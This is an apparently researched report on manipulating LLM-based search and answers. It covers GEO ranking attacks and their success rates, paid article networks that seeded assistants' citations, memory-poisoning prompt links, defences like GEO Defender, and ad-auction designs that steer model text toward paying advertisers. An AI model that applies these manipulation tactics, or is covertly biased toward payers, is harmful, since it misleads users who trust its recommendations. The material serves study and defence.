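A low position in retrieval is a serious handicap, but the right text can overcome it. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 lists of ten products from Amazon's search and tried to promote the last product. Without any changes, it never reached the models' top five, because the models largely kept the order of the list. When the researchers added text to its description using their best method, it came first in 80.3% of trials.

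### GEO-Bench and the case for a common standard

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of editing a description on equal terms. In each trial, a language model received a request and a list of up to ten items, mostly products, and put the items in order. The researchers then edited one item's description and repeated the ranking. They did this for 729 items in 83 lists, taking the median rank over ten shuffled orders because models favour some positions in a list. They measured the effect as follows:

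gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A tent that rises from seventh to fourth in a list of ten gains 3/9, or 0.33.

Some methods used the ranking model's weights to compute text that the model should rank highly. Another tested many additions on the ranking model and kept the most successful. Ten methods had a language model rewrite the description in a fixed style, without using the ranking model. The table gives results for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its last two columns cover two filters: an AI judge that looked for attempts to influence a ranking, and a list of promotional words.

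| Edit to the description | Average gain | Items moved to first place | Edits flagged by the AI judge | Gain left after both filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text computed from the ranker's weights (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.043 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.007 |
| All ten styles' advice combined | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.015 |
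| Repeated testing on the ranker (Llama as writer) | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.054 |
| Repeated testing on the ranker (Qwen as writer) | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.081 |

In a list of ten, the largest gain equals about 1.6 places. Access to the model's weights helped least, probably because the attackers had tuned their text to a different prompt from the one the ranker used. Repeated testing helped most, but its lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant. On GPT-4o-mini, the hardest of the four language models to influence, no method gained more than 0.099.

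Nimase and colleagues call the fixed-style rewrites "white-hat", the SEO term for methods that follow the rules. That label may be too generous for some of them, because a model asked to add quotations or statistics to a product description can add genuine ones only if it has a source for them.

The filters also flagged honest text. Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 6% of the unedited descriptions, and adding the word list raised that share to 10%. A setting chosen to flag 5% of unedited descriptions, based on four of the datasets, flagged 43% in the fifth. A shop that adopted such a filter without testing it on its own catalogue could penalise almost half of its honest sellers.

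The benchmark has no retrieval stage, so it tests only what happens after a page has been retrieved, and its results depend heavily on details of the test. When Nimase and colleagues scored one method's texts with that method's own evaluation program and then with theirs, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The 24% in the table and the 80.3% that Jin and colleagues reported are therefore of little help in judging which method is stronger.

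Wen and colleagues proposed a common evaluation standard in October 2026 to address this problem. They describe each edit by the part of the source it changes, the operation it performs and the signal it is meant to send. Moving a test result to the top of the Alder's page, for example, changes the document's structure by reordering it, to make the evidence more prominent. Evaluators would state which edits they allow and what those edits must preserve, so that readers would know when a method limited to adding one sentence is being compared with one that may rewrite the whole page.

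The proposal also separates three comparisons that are easy to confuse: between kinds of edit, between programs that search for good edits, and between the AI systems under attack. Evaluators would report separately how visible the edited source becomes and how well the system still performs the user's task. They would also say whether the source had to be retrieved or was given directly to the model. The standard is so far a framework in a position paper, and its value will depend on whether other researchers adopt it. It could help with the problem of honest editing, because an evaluation can require edits to leave every factual claim unchanged.

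### Does retrieval remove the old spam?

Some 2026 papers repeat the finding that retrieval removes classical search spam while content aimed at AI systems still gets through. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), which tests defences against fluent misinformation, puts the share of classical spam removed at 98.2%. Li and colleagues go further and write that manipulation aimed at the generating model succeeds where classical spam fails. Both papers cite *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026).

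Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam page that Google had returned for it. The pages used five old techniques, including link farms and keyword stuffing. The researchers put each query to nine AI search products three times. On average, the products ran no search for 15.7% of the queries. When they did search, retrieval missed 98.2% of the spam pages, and the final stage left 85.2% of the spam pages that were retrieved out of the answer's references. At those rates, about 22 of every 10,000 attempts would get a spam page cited (10,000 × 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148).

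"Filtering" may be the wrong word for this impressive result, because the team counted a page as blocked whenever it was missing from the retrieved sources, whatever the reason. Most of the products rewrite the user's query before searching. When the researchers ran rewritten queries on Google, 98.16% of them failed to return the original spam page. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from changing the query rather than from recognising spam. The researchers had also chosen pages that succeeded on Google for one exact query, so almost any change of query or search engine would probably find fewer of them.

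The evidence for the second half of the finding is weaker. Chen and colleagues built 450 test websites for invented brands, using seven tactics designed for AI search and two comparison types. They asked the systems for recommendations but restricted the search to their own domain, so the sites competed only with each other, not with the rest of the web. The percentages they report are each tactic's share of all successes, not the chance that an attack succeeds. The two strongest tactics were splitting text into short passages and anticipating the rewritten query. Chen and colleagues classed these as attacks on retrieval and on query rewriting, not on the model that writes the answer. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the test pages.

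*Counter-GEO-Bench* fairly describes this result as showing that such tactics still reach the summarisation stage. Li and colleagues claim more than the experiment showed, although tests by Nimase and Jin independently suggest that edited text can sway a model once the text has been retrieved.

The defences that AI answer systems inherit from search mostly work at the retrieval stage, where they check a page's links, its host's reputation and the usual signs of spam. A fluent paid article on a respected site can pass all of these checks, and the model then has to evaluate it with little information about where it came from.

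### Paid articles in nine assistants

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial GEO operation from its publishing accounts to the answers of live AI assistants. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the names of the vendor's other clients to find more accounts, and identified 3,755 on three Chinese publishing platforms. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid for. Many were product rankings with the client at the top. On one of the platforms, Bilibili, the median account had nine followers, so the operation probably did not depend on human subscribers.

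The researchers bought two articles and inferred payment for the rest from patterns, such as several accounts promoting the same obscure brand on the same day. In a manual check on Bilibili, about 92% of the accounts their rule had accepted belonged in the network.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network targeted. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% had an author in the network. The share rose to 7.2% when they included likely copies on other sites, and to 20% when they included every page that named the client, some of which were genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest share on the strictest measure, 18%, and drew heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT's share was zero on both of the stricter measures and 16% on the loosest. Ordinary questions would presumably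 bring up fewer of these pages, since the researchers chose categories where the network was active.

The effect on recommendations is less certain. In a second set of 14 questions, the answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. In the first set, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time when none did. A popular product could attract both more coverage and more recommendations, so this difference does not prove that the articles worked. Clients that had published more articles in the previous year were not named more often.

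A bicycle maker in the network appeared in 1,185 articles, many of which named it king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the bicycle maker's title to commercial promotion. A public record could also limit the network's influence. When asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, assistants mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers.

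In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a generative engine optimisation (GEO) service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. The country's internet regulator then began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including malicious GEO marketing. Among the network's main Bilibili accounts, titles promising a ranking fell from 50% of paid articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. A filter trained on the old rankings would have missed many of the new articles, so Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead.

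Some companies try to influence AI answers without relying on retrieval. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, meant to change what the assistant remembers about a company. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries (quoted in Schneier, *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, 2026). Many were behind buttons for summarising a page. Microsoft found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Spam filters for web pages would not help, because the influence comes from the assistant's memory and not from a retrieved page.

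### A defence for the second hurdle

Li and colleagues propose a defence, GEO Defender, that works after the first retrieval. It has two parts. The first is a reranker that learns from examples to place an original page above its GEO-rewritten copy, and to place another relevant page above that copy as well. Training acts on the change from an existing reranker:

correction = log (new ranking probability / old ranking probability)

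A negative correction demotes the page. The training also penalises the reranker for treating the two honest pages differently, so that it keeps most of the original judgement of relevance. The second part is a set of guidelines on using sources, which another model drafts by comparing successful and failed defences. The answering model receives these guidelines with the question and needs no retraining.

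The researchers took ten web pages per query, rewrote one with one of seven GEO methods, and let the reranker pass five to the model. Across five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.32% to 6.20%. A filter for unnatural text had almost no effect because the rewritten pages read well. The defence also worked against the four methods not used in training, though less consistently against two of them.

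The researchers also measured how much the answers used the unaltered pages, compared with answers written when no pages had been altered. The figure averaged 94.12% with the defence and 87.80% without it, so the defence restored some of the use of honest sources. For GPT-5.5, however, the defence lowered the figure from 89.66% to 86.68%. A simple instruction to be wary of manipulated sources did worse, lowering GPT-5.5's figure to 71.67%. Answer quality, as another AI model judged it, hardly changed.

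None of these figures measures how often the defence wrongly rejects content. The experiment treats every rewritten page as an attack, although Li and colleagues stress that the rewriting preserves the facts. A tent maker who used the same methods to present accurate information more clearly would also count as an attacker. The demotion also looks harsh. Half of the candidate pages reach the model in any case, so many of the rewritten pages would probably have been used in their original form. A defence that only cancelled the benefit of rewriting, as Penguin does with bought links, would return them to that level, but this one pushes them down to about 6%.

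### What Google and Microsoft prohibit

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and its policy now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. Google added the example on 15 May 2026 to clarify the policy and introduced no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Such manipulation carries the same penalties as other spam.

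The policy has no category for manipulating AI answers, but some of its existing categories would fit a network like the one Tang and colleagues found. For example, Google prohibits producing large numbers of unhelpful pages to manipulate rankings and treats spam accounts on hosting services as abuse. Its rule on paid articles fits less well because it concerns links that pass on ranking credit. A paid article can influence an AI answer simply by naming the Alder, without a link that the publisher could mark as "sponsored" under Google's rules.

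Microsoft's rules for Bing are more detailed. Search Engine Journal reports that the rewritten guidelines extend the old section on keyword stuffing to "Artificially Engineered Language", which includes content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Read literally, that could cover much ordinary GEO. Another section prohibits trying to interfere with the language models behind Bing and Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* notes that the guidelines now also mention the search results Bing supplies to other AI systems. When Microsoft first banned hidden instructions to its models in web pages, it threatened demotion or delisting, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*.

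Such penalties work best against a site with something to lose, such as J.C. Penney's. The accounts in the Chinese network are cheap and often short-lived. Of those that joined in 2025, 56% had published no paid article in the 60 days before the researchers collected their data. Delisting one of them does the vendor little harm, and the client's own website may not have broken any rule.

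## The segment auction: selling the retrieval step of an answer

A tent maker who pays a GEO vendor is trying to change what an assistant retrieves without the operator's permission. The operator could instead sell that influence directly. In 2024 Hajiaghayi and colleagues published the first full design for such a sale, which they call a segment auction. They tested the proposal on made-up advertisers but did not deploy it.

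The design works like RAG, except that the retriever searches a database of advertisements instead of documents. Each auction sells a segment, a stretch of text that can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole answer.

### From bid to sentence

For each segment, the auction runs as follows:

1. The retriever gives every advertisement a relevance score, q, for the user's question. Each advertiser submits a bid, b, for a click.
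2. The auction multiplies q by b, and then multiplies the result by a random number.
3. The advertisement with the highest final score wins.
4. The winner pays, for each click, the smallest bid that would still have won.
5. The language model receives the winning advertisement along with the question and writes the segment, including a mention of the advertiser and a link.

The random numbers come from a distribution that makes each advertisement's chance of winning equal to its share of the total:

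chance of selecting ad i = qᵢbᵢ / (q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + … + qₙbₙ)

This way of weighting by bids comes from *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposed a separate auction for every token (a word or part of a word), with each advertiser supplying its own language model.

Suppose a shopper asks for a good two-person tent, and three tent makers bid. The Alder fits the request best. The Cedar, a large family tent, fits it worst, but its maker bids the most.

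| Advertisement | Relevance q | Bid b per click | q × b | Chance of selection | Average price per click if selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 0.5 | $1 | 0.5 | 26% | $0.45 |
| Birch | 0.3 | $2 | 0.6 | 32% | $0.87 |
| Cedar | 0.2 | $4 | 0.8 | 42% | $1.64 |

The least relevant advertisement is the most likely to appear. If all three bid the same amount, the bids would cancel out and the chances would be 50%, 30% and 20%. The bidding has therefore roughly doubled the Cedar's chance and halved the Alder's.

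The same reversal occurs in one of the paper's test cases, where the user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. BookHaven, an online bookshop, has a relevance of 0.87 and bids 1. MassMart, a discount warehouse, has a relevance of 0.31 and bids 3. MassMart wins 28% of the time and BookHaven 26%.

"Relevance" also has a narrow meaning here, because Hajiaghayi and colleagues assume that q is proportional to the chance that a user will click on the advertisement. An eye-catching advertisement for a leaky tent could therefore score well.

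### Honest bids and fair shares

To see how the price is set, suppose the random numbers are 0.8 for the Alder, 1.5 for the Birch and 2.0 for the Cedar. The final scores are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, so the Cedar wins. The Cedar's maker would have needed a bid of 0.9 / (0.2 × 2.0), or $2.25, to match the Birch's score, so it pays $2.25 per click instead of the $4 it bid.

Because the price depends on the other advertisers' scores, the Cedar's maker gains nothing by misstating what a click is worth to it. If a click is worth $4, any bid above $2.25 wins at the same price, and a bid below $2.25 loses a profitable click. If a click is worth $2, a bid of $4 would win it at a loss of 25 cents. Economists call such an auction truthful because an advertiser does best by bidding its real value, whatever the others do. This is convenient for an operator because advertisers don't need to guess each other's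 bids.

Averaged over all possible draws, the expected payment per click is:

payment = (w / q) × [ln((qb + w) / w) − qb / (qb + w)]

Here w is the sum of q × b for all the other advertisements, which is 1.1 in the Cedar's case. The Cedar's expected payment is therefore 5.5 × (0.547 − 0.421), or about $0.69. This includes the 58% of draws in which the Cedar loses and pays nothing. Dividing the expected payment by the Cedar's 42% chance of selection gives its average payment when selected, the $1.64 in the table.

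The proof of truthfulness assumes that relevance does not change as the answer grows and that an advertiser's gains from separate segments add up. Neither assumption is quite realistic for connected prose. In one of the paper's sample answers, an electronics company called Velora won the first sentence and BookHaven won the second, but the model also promoted Velora in the second sentence for free.

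Hajiaghayi and colleagues also prove that the auction maximises what they call logarithmic social welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the advertisers' chances, each weighted by relevance times value. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so maximising this sum leaves every advertiser some chance. The best solution gives each a chance in proportion to its weight, which produces the 26%, 32% and 42% split. An auction that maximised the total value to advertisers would pick the Cedar every time, because its weight, 0.8, is the largest.

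The paper describes this as a balance between efficiency and fairness, but the fairness is between advertisers. The calculation accounts for the shopper only through the likelihood of a click, and it leaves out any reviewer or forum that isn't bidding.

### What the experiments measured

In every experiment, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three-sentence answers to the question about *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In the main test, BookHaven, Velora, MassMart and a coffee chain competed over 500 trials. The researchers compared an auction for each sentence with a single auction that chose three advertisements at once and let the model place them in the answer. To measure quality, they turned each answer into a vector and calculated how similar it was to an answer without advertisements.

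| Auction | Revenue | Relevance of chosen ads | Similarity to ad-free answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ad per sentence, repeats allowed | 0.371 | 0.688 | 0.700 |
| One ad per sentence, no repeats | 0.333 | 0.565 | 0.702 |
| Three ads for the whole answer | 0.238 | 0.569 | 0.715 |
| One ad per sentence, chosen without regard to relevance | 0.379 | 0.552 | 0.698 |

(Revenue and relevance are shares of the highest possible value.)

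Hajiaghayi and colleagues conclude that operators face a trade-off between revenue and quality. Selling three advertisements together brought in 29% to 36% less revenue than selling them sentence by sentence, but produced the answers closest to the ad-free ones. The improvement was only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an operator concerned with this year's revenue would probably not sell them together. With 11 advertisers, the revenue gap shrank to about 6%. The result in the last row is more encouraging for users, because ignoring relevance barely raised revenue and the operator in this test therefore had little reason to do so.

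Similarity to an ad-free answer is a weak test of whether the user got good advice. The paper's sample answers without ads recommend three books, one in each sentence. A sample from the auction held separately for each sentence recommends one book, compares it to a chip maker's technology, then suggests a trip to MassMart and a visit to the coffee chain. The sample from the combined auction recommends two books. Counting useful recommendations would probably have shown a larger loss than comparing vectors did.

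### Making advertisements compete with no advertisement

In the basic auction, an advertiser always wins, even if none of the advertisements is relevant to the question. Several other designs let the operator leave out the advertisements or compare them with unpaid content.

In *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024), the operator starts with a complete organic answer, blends each advertiser's material into a separate copy, and auctions the versions. This gives the operator an unpaid answer to compare with the paid one, although how much the paid answer emphasizes the ad can be part of the commercial deal.

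*LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate store of advertisements but chooses from it in two stages. A language model first reduces the question to a few keywords, and the system makes a shortlist by multiplying each advertisement's similarity to those keywords by its bid. The model then judges which shortlisted advertisement fits best, with "no advertisement" as an option, and the system multiplies these judgements by the bids too. The winner pays enough to have passed both stages.

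The second stage greatly improved matching on a test set of 240 queries that were difficult for simple similarity scores, such as queries that mention one product and then reject it. Similarity alone picked the right advertiser from a pool of 100 for about 63% of the queries. The two-stage version did so for 94.6% with a small language model and 98.7% with a medium-sized one. But every advertiser bid the same amount, so the experiments did not test how well the system prevents a high bidder with an unsuitable product from winning.

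The option to show no advertisement looks fragile in that case because it always counts as a bid of 1. Suppose the model gives "no advertisement" a score of 0.7 and the Cedar 0.2. A bid of $4 takes the Cedar to 0.8, and it wins. A bid of $3 takes it to only 0.6, and it loses, but if the operator counted bids in cents, the same $3 would take it to 60 and it would win easily. An operator could fix this by setting the option's bid deliberately, which would mean deciding how much an answer without advertising is worth.

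Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, make that decision explicit. Their auction adds an organic document to the candidates and calculates its value to the answer from its relevance. That value sets a reserve price, the lowest bid the auction will accept from each advertiser:

reserve price = value of the organic document / relevance of the advertisement

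The main example is a question about what to visit in Hawaii. The organic document has a relevance of 0.80, which the formula turns into a value of about 1.67. The airline SunWing, with a relevance of 0.62, must bid at least 2.70 and bids 3. The skincare brand NovaSkin, with a relevance of 0.49, would have to bid 3.41 but bids only 2, so the auction excludes it. The organic document can also win a sentence, as in a sample answer whose third sentence recommends two museums and some traditional activities and has no advertisement.

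Across 100 trials, the version that runs an auction for each sentence and allows repeats inserted 2.15 advertisements on average, compared with 3 for the original segment auction. It earned 1.64 per advertisement instead of 1.13, and the selected content was more relevant. Han and Dai present this as monetisation without a loss of quality. But revenue per advertisement overstates the gain for a system that shows fewer advertisements. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough total per answer of 3.5, compared with 3.4 for the original. The total falls from about 3.2 to 2.7 in the version without repeats, and from about 2.6 to 2.1 when the auction chooses all the advertisements together, so some of the old trade-off seems to remain.

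The reserve price can also exclude the most relevant advertiser. An advertiser passes if its relevance times its bid is at least the value of the organic document, so a high bid can make up for low relevance. In the tent example, relevance times bid came to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. An organic document worth 0.55 would exclude the Alder, the most relevant tent, and leave the Birch and the Cedar. A later step in the auction can limit how much bids affect the choice among the advertisers that pass, but it can't bring the Alder back. The operator also chooses the formula for the organic document's value, so an operator short of money could lower that value.

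### Bids that act inside the model

*LLM-Auction*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba (2025), removes the separate selection step. The language model receives the question, a profile of the user, and all the candidate advertisements with their bids, then selects advertisements as it writes the answer. Bids don't consistently affect an untrained model's selections, so the researchers trained the model to respond to them. They generated several answers to each question and scored each answer mainly by the sum, across its advertisements, of the bid times the predicted chance of a click. Then they trained the model to prefer the high-scoring answers, collected new clicks and repeated the process. After three rounds, higher bids reliably brought more clicks.

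Each click costs the advertiser its full bid. This is easy to calculate, but an advertiser that wants the most profit now has a reason to bid less than a click is worth to it, as it would not in the segment auction. (Bidding honestly is still the best strategy for an advertiser that wants as many valuable clicks as it can get at a target return on its spending.)

In simulation, with bids between 1 and 100, the trained model earned 170.86 per query, compared with 82.15 for the segment auction and 106.56 for an auction that chose among complete candidate answers. The trained model also showed fewer advertisements than either. But another language model simulated the users, and it clicked on 76% of the trained model's advertisements, a rate no real advertiser could expect. The ranking of the methods may carry over to real users better than the amounts. The score also accounted for little of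 the user experience beyond excessive advertising and faulty formatting, though training discouraged the model from departing far from its earlier behaviour.

A reader could still find the ads in these answers because the model had to print each ad's title unaltered, with an identification tag. Zhao and colleagues required this partly to help the simulated user notice the ads, and left freer forms of advertising to future work.

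Two designs from 2026 go further in that direction. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the neurons that make a model more likely to name a particular brand. An advertiser buys some of these neurons, and the operator amplifies their activity while the model writes. The prompt does not change, and the model retrieves no advertisement. The more neurons the advertiser buys, the more strongly the model recommends the brand.

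In *Token-Level Advertising*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let advertisers influence every token. Each advertiser's reported values produce a shifted version of the next token's probabilities, and the system draws the token from a weighted mixture of these versions. It then gives more weight to the advertisers whose versions made that token more likely. Suppose the makers of the Alder and the Birch start with equal weight, and the word "lightweight" has a probability of 20% in the Alder's version and 10% in the Birch's. If the system draws that word, the Alder's weight rises from one half to two thirds, which increases its influence on the following words. The model might have written "lightweight" without any payment, so labelling the word as an ad would make little sense.

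Both designs are meant to limit the damage to the answer. Yun and colleagues include the answer's quality in the pricing, while Liu and colleagues penalise departures from what the model would have written without payment. But a fluent answer can still be biased, and readers will find it harder to discount paid content that blends smoothly into the text.

### Retrieving advertisements or reweighting documents

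The segment auction sells advertisers a place in the context for their advertisements. An operator could also sell the owner of an ordinary web page a higher score for that page. Qiu and Mei's formula for bid-dependent retrieval covers both cases, since the retrieved set can contain advertisements, web pages or a mixture. They describe advertisements that are stored in the same index as the documents, and conclude that the answer reads as organic.

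For retrieved advertisements, that results from how the operator presents them. The system has to record which advertisement won to charge for clicks. It can tag the advertisement in the index, keep the tag when the advertisement enters the context, and print "Sponsored" beside the text the model writes from it. This works in a shared index or a separate store. The prompt in the segment auction experiments did not ask for a label, and the answers read as organic partly because it told the model to connect the answer and the advertisement "very naturally".

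It is less clear how much text the label should cover. Velora's extra mention appeared in a sentence BookHaven had won, so a label naming only BookHaven would have been incomplete. In another sample answer, BookHaven won all three sentences, and the last one praised "our commitment to fast, reliable shipping" without naming the shop. A label triggered by the advertiser's name would have missed that sentence. Hajiaghayi and colleagues saw a possible advantage in omitting the name, because repeated mentions might make users feel that the model was advertising to them instead of answering. The operator could label the whole answer or show the advertisement in a separate box, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT.

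A more basic difficulty is that reweighting documents can change what the model recommends. In the earlier tent example, a glowing review had a weight of 0.5, and the model recommended the Alder 56% of the time. If the Alder's maker pays the operator to triple the review's score, the review's weight rises to 0.75, the weights of the ten-tent comparison and the forum thread about leaks fall to 0.15 and 0.10, and the model recommends the Alder 73% of the time.

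The payment adds no advertisement to the system and leaves the review unchanged. The magazine that published the review may have received nothing and may not know about the payment. If the operator labeled the review as sponsored, readers might wrongly conclude that the magazine had sold its opinion. The label would also often be unnecessary. The retriever now selects the review in 75% of cases, but it would have done so in 50% anyway, so the payment made the difference in only one in three answers that rely on the review. In those answers, the main effect is that the comparison or the forum thread is missing, and the operator has no way to label a missing page.

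Citations do not solve this. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, so a thread that drops out of retrieval also drops out of the citations. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues for this reason that citations are not enough when the wider pool of candidates stays hidden. It also suggests that operators should label answers only on clear evidence, such as a sponsorship marker, because broad labelling would produce too many false alarms. That rule is sensible for retrieved advertisements, which can carry a marker, but it would leave answers that rely on reweighted documents unlabelled.

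So far this kind of bidding seems to be more developed for advertisements than for documents. *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (2025) reports that even ordinary advertising systems had mostly left bids out of retrieval and used them only in a later ranking stage, and it proposes a retriever that takes them into account. All of its candidates are advertisements, so an operator can still label whichever one wins. But a retriever can score text without a label marking it as an advertisement or a magazine review, and an operator could apply a similar method to an index of web pages.

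An operator that did so could still tell users, by putting a notice on the answer that payment had affected the choice of sources. This would follow the FTC staff's 2002 approach to paid inclusion that distorts rankings. The notice would be accurate and would not imply that the magazine had done anything wrong. But if many companies paid, it would appear on nearly every shopping answer, and the shopper would still not know which tent had benefited.

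## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of answer independence

OpenAI sells advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers. It says the advertisements do not affect what the answers contain and has promised that they never will, a commitment it calls answer independence.

### From a US test to 89 countries

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", as Deda (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that ads would appear at the bottom of answers for US users on the free plan and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription, according to Fortune (2026).

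The test began on 9 February with advertisers such as Target, Ford and Adobe, at $60 per thousand views. AdExchanger reported that OpenAI had approached several clients of Adthena, a search analytics company, and that most declined because of the cost and the lack of data on chatbot advertising. By 31 August, ChatGPT advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

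OpenAI shows no advertisements to subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans, or to users it believes are under 18. Free users can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI changed several of its rules after launch. The table compares the terms at launch, mostly from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), with those of late 2026, mostly from its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* and its advertiser guide *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

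| | February 2026 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees advertisements | Logged-in adults in the US on Free and Go | Free and Go users in many countries, and people who have not logged in |
| Where they appear | Below the answer | Below the answer and, in a test, while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Which one comes first | The most relevant | Depends on relevance and bids |
| Price | $60 per thousand views | Bids per thousand views or per click, with $3 to $5 a click suggested at first |
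| Excluded topics | "Sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics |

OpenAI extended advertising to logged-out users in May, when advertisers were struggling to spend their budgets because ChatGPT showed too few advertisements, according to The Keyword. By November, OpenAI seems to have had more advertising space than it could fill. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had brought in two advertising technology companies to find more buyers.

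OpenAI also loosened its policy on health advertisements. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that in August the company was allowing some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. None of these changes put paid material into the text of an answer.

### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

In October 2026 OpenAI described the system that selects advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives these steps:

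1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and vectors, and uses them to find possible advertisements.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, along with the advertiser's targeting and budget.
4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check drops advertisements that are unsuitable or arrive too late.

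A separate model writes a neutral introduction for each advertisement. ChatGPT runs two retrieval systems on the same conversation, one that looks for sources and one that looks for advertisements. Answer independence amounts to a claim that nothing passes from the advertising system to the source system. OpenAI says the two use separate services, models and code, so ChatGPT still answers if the advertising system fails.

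Advertisers write "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant and set a maximum bid, but they cannot buy exact keywords. OpenAI calls the auction a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but does not give a formula. In the usual version, the advertisement with the highest value of bid multiplied by relevance always wins, as it would in the segment auction without the random numbers. ChatGPT shows the winning advertisement in a box under the answer, while the segment auction gives the winner a sentence in the answer itself.

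OpenAI's documents do not establish that it chooses the advertisement only after ChatGPT has finished the answer, an order that would prevent the choice from affecting that answer. The help page lists "personalized model responses" among the signals for personalised advertisements, so the system can use ChatGPT's text, but that text could be earlier replies in the same conversation. In the image test, the advertisement appears before the image is ready and disappears when the image is finished. The check for late advertisements also suggests that the advertising and answering systems run side by side. Buchodi's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* reports that, in traffic captured from consenting users' phones, advertisements arrived in the same data stream as the response while the response was still coming in.

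Whether the advertisement is chosen before or after the answer probably matters less than what the answering model receives. OpenAI says that by default ChatGPT cannot see the advertisements it shows. If so, an advertisement cannot directly influence the answer, even if it is chosen first. Choosing the advertisement last would not guarantee independence, because money could already have affected the sources or the model's training.

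The one documented way for an advertisement to enter an answer is for a user to select "Ask ChatGPT" on it, which shares it with the model. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's responses about shared advertisements, but the model then has the advertiser's words in its context. If the user's settings allow it, ChatGPT can also refer back to that conversation in later chats. A shopper who asks about an advertisement calling the Alder "fully waterproof" might see the claim again weeks later. This is very different from hidden payment because the user chose to share the advertisement, but the user may not expect the claim to reappear.

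### What the promise leaves open

The launch post states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The help page adds that advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter" the responses. These promises clearly rule out selling a tent maker a better position in the answer or favouring it in return for buying advertisements. It is less clear how they apply to commercial relationships that involve no advertisement.

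The shopping results are the nearest example, because some companies are involved in both the results and the advertising. Target and Shopify supply ChatGPT's shopping system. Target was also one of the first advertisers, and in September 2026 Shopify became OpenAI's first e-commerce partner for advertising, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Advertisers can also use product feeds in their campaigns, as SE Ranking's *How to advertise on ChatGPT* explains.

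OpenAI says that the product results are not advertisements, and its advertising documents offer no way to buy a place in them. But a shop with a complete and current feed may appear more often than a shop without one. If the feed costs nothing, this is not paid inclusion, although it changes the pool of products in a similar way. When Qiu and Mei surveyed the field in May, OpenAI was also building tools for buying inside ChatGPT, including Instant Checkout. A commission on such purchases would give an operator a reason to favour participating shops even if it sold no advertisements.

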